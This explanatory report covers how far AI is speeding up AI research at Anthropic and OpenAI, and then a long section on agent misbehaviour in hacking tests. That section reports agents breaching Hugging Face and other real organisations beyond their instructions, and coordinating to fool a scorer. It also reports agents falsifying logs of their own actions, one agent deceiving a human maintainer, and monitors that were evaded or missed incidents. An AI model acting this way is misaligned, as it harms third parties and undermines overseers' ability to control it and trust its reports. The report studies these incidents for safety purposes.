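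Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

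Favaro and Wright reported in September 2026 that the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, researchers would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. That speedup is modest, but the share rose very quickly.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices it charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as the staff worked.

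Running time measures effort, and agents can run for a long time without achieving much. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But its computing capacity had grown a lot too, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Perhaps the most convincing sign that agents save time is that researchers now ask their colleagues for less help with broken infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for it.

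Over six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures.

### Why more code is not proportionally faster research

An eightfold increase in lines of code probably means a less than eightfold increase in software, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reanalyzed data from METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers and found that they added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

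Some of the extra code is also worth less, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had not thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, or it would have paid for the work already. Counting them as four years saved would therefore greatly exaggerate what the company gained.

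Even when AI writes useful code, it speeds up only part of a researcher's job, so Amdahl's law applies again. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent coding, three waiting for experiments and two deciding what to do. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes about 0.6 days and the project takes 5.6, which makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take five days.

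The example assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa points out that this can't be true of Anthropic if coding was half the job. Even if coding had taken no time, the engineers would have had only twice as much time for everything else, so they could have finished only twice as many projects and written twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much. The extra code must therefore have replaced some of the other work (a researcher might build a tool to test fifty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test), or much of it must be worth very little.

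Kwa's calculation explores the more optimistic possibility. It uses a standard formula from economics in which research output depends equally on code and on everything else:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour of coding would produce only about four times as much code as before.

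The result is much more sensitive to how much of the code is useful. The 2025 trial found about 1.8 times as many lines for the same task, taking the middle of its range. Correcting for that leaves 4.4 times as much real code and 2.1 times as much research. If half of the remaining code is nearly worthless, the research gain falls to about 1.5 times. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree, and one colleague thinks wordy and low-value code could account for most of the apparent gain. Anthropic could narrow this range by checking how much of its new code anyone uses.

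Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem of counting code, but METR's 2025 trial showed that their answers can be unreliable. METR also found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

It is also hard to know what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings:

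- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI.
- AI is as useful as hiring four times as many people of the same quality.
- AI is as useful as making everyone at the company four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings.

The last of these is by far the most impressive and the most direct input to estimates of progress. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic was far from reaching it, and its own rough guess for Mythos Preview was a speed-up of 1.55 times. This is consistent with *My picture of the present in AI*, which estimates that the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later.

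The estimates in Anthropic's surveys have nevertheless risen steeply. The forum commenter wunan cites an earlier median estimate of 2x among heavy users, and suspects that even this was inflated. By October 2026, the highest estimates in informal staff polls had reached 12x. Different people answered different questions, so the trend is rough, but a constant tendency to exaggerate would not explain the rise.

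### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Making researchers four times as fast speeds up AI progress by less than a factor of four, because they still need computing hardware for their experiments. Redwood Research estimates that if staff become X times as fast but have no more hardware for experiments, software progress speeds up by a factor of X^0.55, or about 2.1 when X = 4.

Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. If algorithmic progress is 2.15 times as fast, overall progress therefore rises to 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times its former pace.

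The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. The exponent is low if hardware for experiments is the main constraint and high if labour is. The table applies the formula to several of the estimates above.

| How much faster staff work | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Overall progress, exponent 0.55 | Overall progress, exponent 0.7 |
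|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's estimate) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March survey) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times (highest October polls) | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 times |

To double the pace of progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast with the middle exponent, 3.7 times with the highest and 21 times with the lowest. When Anthropic released the March figure, it said doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or an uplift of about 40 times. Redwood Research is right to doubt this, because even with the lowest exponent, making everyone 40 times as fast would more than double progress. Anthropic's statement makes sense only if its survey measured something much weaker than a speed-up in everything its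 staff do.

Given this evidence, someone in spring 2026 could reasonably have believed that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by anywhere from 10% to 80%. Measuring how quickly the models themselves improve avoids the guesses about code, surveys and exponents, but makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement AI caused.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. METR had access to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training hardware, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a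 future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. It compared how quickly the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

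The interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One explanation is that the data understate how fast Anthropic was improving before, which would exaggerate the recent speedup. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. METR could not say which explanation was right.

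METR then combined the index with the other evidence it had seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project thought Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, according to Brinsa, the company said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report.

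#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. A company could also speed up by hiring faster, buying more hardware or having a run of good ideas. METR is confident faster growth in training hardware was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Redwood Research's middle exponent, that requires staff to work about 3.5 times as fast, which is more than twice Redwood's guess for the spring. Either the effect of AI grew quickly over the summer, the guess was too low, or METR gives AI too much credit.

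Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers an even larger effect on staff. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Like Redwood Research, Cotra starts from the premise that algorithms must improve much more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and hardware for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.

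Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress doubles, researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so after several months they need more labour to keep up the same pace. This brings the estimate to about ten times. Cotra notes that it matches the informal polls, in which staff estimated about twelve, but this agreement is only weak support for either figure. METR gave the polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

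There is also little direct evidence of AI's role. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. The 80% figure is best understood as the informed opinion of people who had seen unusually good data.

#### What Anthropic redacted

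Readers cannot check that opinion, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes measures of progress at intermediate stages, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

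Mowshowitz suggests that METR could show only part of its evidence publicly, and that the full case is stronger. That may be so, and the redacted evidence did move METR towards its conclusion. But METR also says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so it did not settle the matter even for the people who saw it.

METR was fairly independent. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. These are ordinary conflicts, and METR's willingness to report them is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic's ability to decline requests is a more serious limitation. Anthropic called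 off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

#### Whether it was a one-off jump

A company can improve its scores suddenly by training a much larger model, and Mythos was a new, larger kind of Claude. If that explains the whole rise, Anthropic made one big step and then went back to its usual pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of public models alone could support this reading. METR could also include models that Anthropic had not released, whose scores kept rising faster than the old trend. Adding recent models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

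There could have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure but still large. With few models on either side of the jump, it is hard to tell a steady increase in pace from a jump with a smaller increase after it.

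Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure. Companies also train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and METR notes that this could have inflated the estimate. The index covers well-specified tasks, on which agents do much better than on open-ended research, so the models' ability to choose research questions may not be improving twice as fast as before.

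Despite these doubts, METR's assessment is considerably better evidence than any count of code or survey of staff. It measures the models instead of the effort put into them, and nearly every version of the analysis shows some acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the METR team had not expected to find much, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A speed-up of at least 30% seems likely and a doubling is plausible, though how much of it AI caused is less certain.

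### What a doubling implies about an intelligence explosion

If METR is right, AI research can speed up a lot while people still do essential parts of it. According to Bot Mutiny, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though Anthropic researchers had seen "signs of life". This supports METR's earlier criticism that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration before full automation. The speedup would also mean that people already have about half as long as before to study each level of ability before the next one arrives.

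But a doubling in the pace of progress does not show that progress will keep accelerating. In the growth model used by Chan and colleagues, continued acceleration depends on whether r is above 1. In their example with r at about 1.39, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months, again in less than five more, and again in less than two and a half. With r at 0.8, the pace could also double if many automated researchers started work at once, but it would then slow, returning to its old level about 15 months later.

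Both examples assume full automation, so neither describes Anthropic in 2026. But they show that the same doubling could be an early stage of an explosion or a temporary boost. METR compared the average pace in two periods, which can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second.

Cotra argues that a lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress would be a sign of compounding. Because ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of help from AI would speed up progress only temporarily. If progress has stayed at twice its old pace for months without faster growth in hardware, AI's contribution must have kept growing. Cotra calculates that extrapolating this pattern leads to superintelligence within a year, but calls the extrapolation naive.

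The argument is sound if AI caused most of the acceleration and the acceleration has lasted, but much weaker if a large part came from the jump to Mythos or from other changes in late 2025. A year is also a short time in which to see diminishing returns. And AI's contribution could keep growing, but too slowly to meet the standard for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues proposed.

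Hardware growth is another reason for caution. METR ruled out faster growth in training hardware as the cause, but Anthropic's hardware was still growing at roughly its usual rate. A software-driven explosion would have to continue with hardware roughly fixed. Doubling the pace is easier when the supply of chips is growing, because researchers can run more and larger experiments.

Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. This would be very important if it held up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts. The public therefore has a fairly good estimate of how fast Anthropic has been progressing, but very little of the evidence about what happens next. Regularly publishing index scores for unreleased models would help a lot. If the accelerating example were right, the pace would double again within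 five months, which would be hard to miss even in data this noisy.

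## Observed misbehaviour by current AI systems

Faster AI research would be much less worrying if the agents doing it reliably stayed within their instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions during tests of hacking ability and acted against real companies or people. None of these incidents was a loss of control, because the developers could still shut down and retrain the models afterwards. But the disclosures are the most detailed records so far of what capable agents do when a task is very hard and nobody is watching closely.

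### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI turned off its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages.

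The misbehaviour started in training, two months before the attack. On May 8, an agent had a spreadsheet task that required online documents it could not reach, so it tried to break through the package server to get them. On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some agents were reaching the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team noticed part of this around then.

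Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the clearer warnings that followed. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. A security alert led staff to the run the next day, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not yet realise how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

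OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests and meant each to work alone. On July 8, agents found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work at METR and Redwood Research.

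Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set, which OpenAI had not intended. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They assumed that OpenAI's scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool it. But the scorer did not read the records, and the agents could have received full marks by just submitting the flags.

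This effort led the agents to attack Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. On July 11, agents broke into the company's own systems, and about 700 eventually took part. By July 13, they had run their own code in 41 parts of the system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents had stopped early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

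When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data. On July 19, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff back to ExploitGym, and on July 20 they found credentials matching those stolen from Hugging Face. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain control of the package server. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21, ten weeks after the first note.

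OpenAI removed the accounts that agents had created, cut off the test environment's outside connections and shut down the family of models mainly responsible. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had mainly covered agents that write code inside the company, and OpenAI extended it to training and evaluations. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

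OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But staff had received an alert in June and let the run continue, so the expectation that staff will pause a run after an alert may matter more than the extra monitoring.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

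| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scorer and less to steal answers.

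The agents understood their instructions. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and concluded that it should continue. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

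The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, although all of these falsifications were small tests of the technique. The agents' reasoning about these tests was about the automated scorer. Agents often tried to evade automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

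These findings have important limits. Under the scope they agreed with OpenAI, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse. They could not run the main model themselves. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that took time to catch and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators can't rule out that it lied to them. Lermen predicted that people would have to oversee large numbers of agents through summaries written by AI, and the investigators already had to rely on such summaries.

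OpenAI examined the training of the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training procedure rewarded it for doing so. During one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use. Unauthorised messages between agents became more serious, though not much more common. Training had therefore probably taught the model some of what it did in July.

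### The Anthropic and UK incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

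| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and carried on |
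| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It suggested that the models had reasonably believed what they were told. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

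By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that would have required it to stop, and had been reckless about the harm it could do. Anthropic had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 still attacked when the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of output from the run without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise them as coming from a real system.

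When Anthropic restarted the research model, it usually continued its attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to restrain, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. It says each agent in the four incidents worked alone and none tried to conceal what it had done.

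AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape any containment to take these actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone confronted it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world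 harm.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds. This does not fully explain their behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The deception matters more than the hacking here, because AISI had asked the agents to hack something but not to deceive anyone.

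### How often models misbehave

The test was unusually permissive, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so nine runs out of 43 is not a general rate of misbehaviour. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AISI examined five leading models in a broader set of tests in July, and that all five tried to cheat on hacking tasks, at rates between 8% and 14%.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident to compare its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after describing their environment, correctly, as a simulation. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would attack a real target, although Mythos 5 had also described its environment as a simulation when its targets were real.

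How often a model misbehaves also depends heavily on the instructions and software around it. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software from its public products. Agents that build new models may not run with the same protections.

A rate of misbehaviour that seems low can still produce many incidents. Anthropic had 30,000 agents in August. If each did one task a day and misbehaved seriously in one task out of 10,000, the company would have three serious incidents every day.

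AI systems have also misbehaved in ways unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, describe how Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and how Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for a user's credentials. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled material. Sabotaged code and false labels are especially relevant to automated research because developers use code and labelled data to build the next model.

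### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic regularly assesses the risk that its models will sabotage its work or otherwise contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, found no sign that its models consistently pursued dangerous misaligned goals, but it did find limited misalignment in particular contexts. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview had the abilities needed for successful sabotage, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people can't read.

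Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August because of the hacking incidents, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026). The post also reports that about half of the text processed by Anthropic's internal agents goes through an automatic monitor at some point, and that a second stage selects about 50 runs a week for people to review. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it.

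METR's criticisms mostly concern what Anthropic might be missing. METR objected that the February report neglected acceleration before full automation. It also had a staff member spend three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring, and that person found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed only some of them.

The incidents are consistent with the conclusion that Claude has no coherent harmful goals, since each involved a model pursuing its assigned task. But they cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to tell whether a model has such goals. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it did not discover the January incident until August. Anthropic would probably take even longer to detect a model that misbehaved more carefully.

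### Task pursuit or goals of their own

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all explain the incidents as agents pursuing their tasks too far. On this view, training rewards models for completing tasks, so they learn to treat even rules and other people's security as obstacles. The agents' stated motives support this view. So does the heavy involvement of agents that had impossible tasks and so could not succeed honestly.

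Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

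This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can cause this kind of behaviour, but not proof that it caused the incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on.

Some of what happened at OpenAI is harder to explain as the pursuit of a task. Some agents risked ruining their own chance of success by running experiments to gather information for the others. Other agents persuaded one agent to end its run while it still had a very large budget for further work. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do these things. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one people get.

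The sacrifices may have less alarming explanations. Many of these agents believed they had already seen their flag in a way that would disqualify them, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents when given a tool for doing so, and the model may have carried this habit over to the message board. The agents' loyalty to one another helped the attack, whatever its cause.

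Task pursuit is the better explanation overall. The investigators found no agents that were trying to preserve themselves, gain lasting power or influence a future model. But a model that cares more about passing a test than about other people's property is still misaligned, because OpenAI did not want its models to have those priorities. Agents that falsify records to pass a test are also covertly pursuing a goal that their developers did not intend, which is scheming on a small scale. Unlike a model with long-term plans, they would presumably have stopped once they had their scores.

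Whether a model is pursuing high scores or hidden long-term goals matters most for what a company should do next. Developers can test for score-seeking by giving models tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, but a model with hidden long-term goals might pass such a test because it knew that people were watching. The incidents are fairly good evidence that current models pursue high scores, but almost no evidence about whether they have hidden long-term goals.

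### What hacking tests can tell us about research agents

A reasonable objection is that these agents hacked because people had asked them to. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The developers had also turned off safeguards, and OpenAI let some agents work for much longer than its customers can run them. Longer reasoning made agents more likely to join the message board.

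The first signs at OpenAI came from ordinary training tasks. The agents that started using the package server in May were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein file. In another task, an agent had to publish a social media post showing a particular time. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time. An agent doing AI research also has long, difficult tasks, a score to raise and access to a company's computers, and some of its tasks will be impossible for reasons nobody has noticed.

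Research agents that cheat would probably fake results rather than break into systems. The agents at OpenAI put most of their effort into making failed tasks look successful. If research agents did the same, a company might believe that a training method worked when it did not, or that a new model was safe because it had passed a falsified test. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, but nobody outside the company would notice false results. Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate a different danger, that AI systems could get around containment and act outside their intended environment. Both could happen, but false results seem more likely to come first, because agents already routinely try to cheat scorers.

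Wijk and colleagues think that the agents achieved things as a group that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone, which is perhaps the most important lesson for automated research. One agent coordinated much of the early work by assigning jobs to others, which passed on parts of those jobs. Within days, the agents had set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and a way to sign messages so that others could not impersonate them. But their cooperation often broke down. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

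Having many agents involved did not make it more likely that one would raise the alarm. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. If hundreds of human employees knew about such a plan, a company could hope that at least one would report it. But almost all of these agents were copies of one model, so Bowkis and colleagues' warning about shared errors seems to apply to misconduct as well as mistakes.

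Companies can't avoid this by keeping research agents apart, because the agents are more useful when they can cooperate. Wen and colleagues deliberately gave their nine agents a forum. OpenAI's agents set up a forum themselves, and OpenAI took weeks to understand its purpose.

Monitoring might catch such behaviour, but monitors can make the same mistakes as the model they watch. Anthropic ran several new monitors on the records of its three original incidents. The monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. However, monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

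People were also falling behind in the work of building AI itself. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including some that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

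## What researchers and forecasters believe

Nobody can measure loss of control directly, and AI companies keep much of their evidence private, so the opinions of people who have seen that evidence are somewhat informative. Many of these people consider automated AI research one of the most serious risks from AI. They disagree much more about whether it would cause an intelligence explosion. Very few of their probability estimates are backed by a track record.

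### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the most detailed study of these opinions. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

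Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six people worried that whoever automated research first could gain lasting power over everyone else, which, like the other outcomes they feared, could happen without an AI system that schemes.

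Far fewer were sure that automated research would create a feedback loop. In the follow-up essay *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counts 16 people who expressed doubt about it at some point. At least 11 must therefore have both expressed doubt about the loop and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

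Company researchers mostly thought that steadily improving existing methods would be enough for full automation, while academics more often thought it would take a breakthrough. Of the 21 people who gave Field a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. Both groups tended to think that coming up with good research ideas would be harder for AI than carrying them out.

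These numbers can't be generalised to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, but someone who had never thought much about self-improving AI was still less likely to be invited, and probably less likely to accept.

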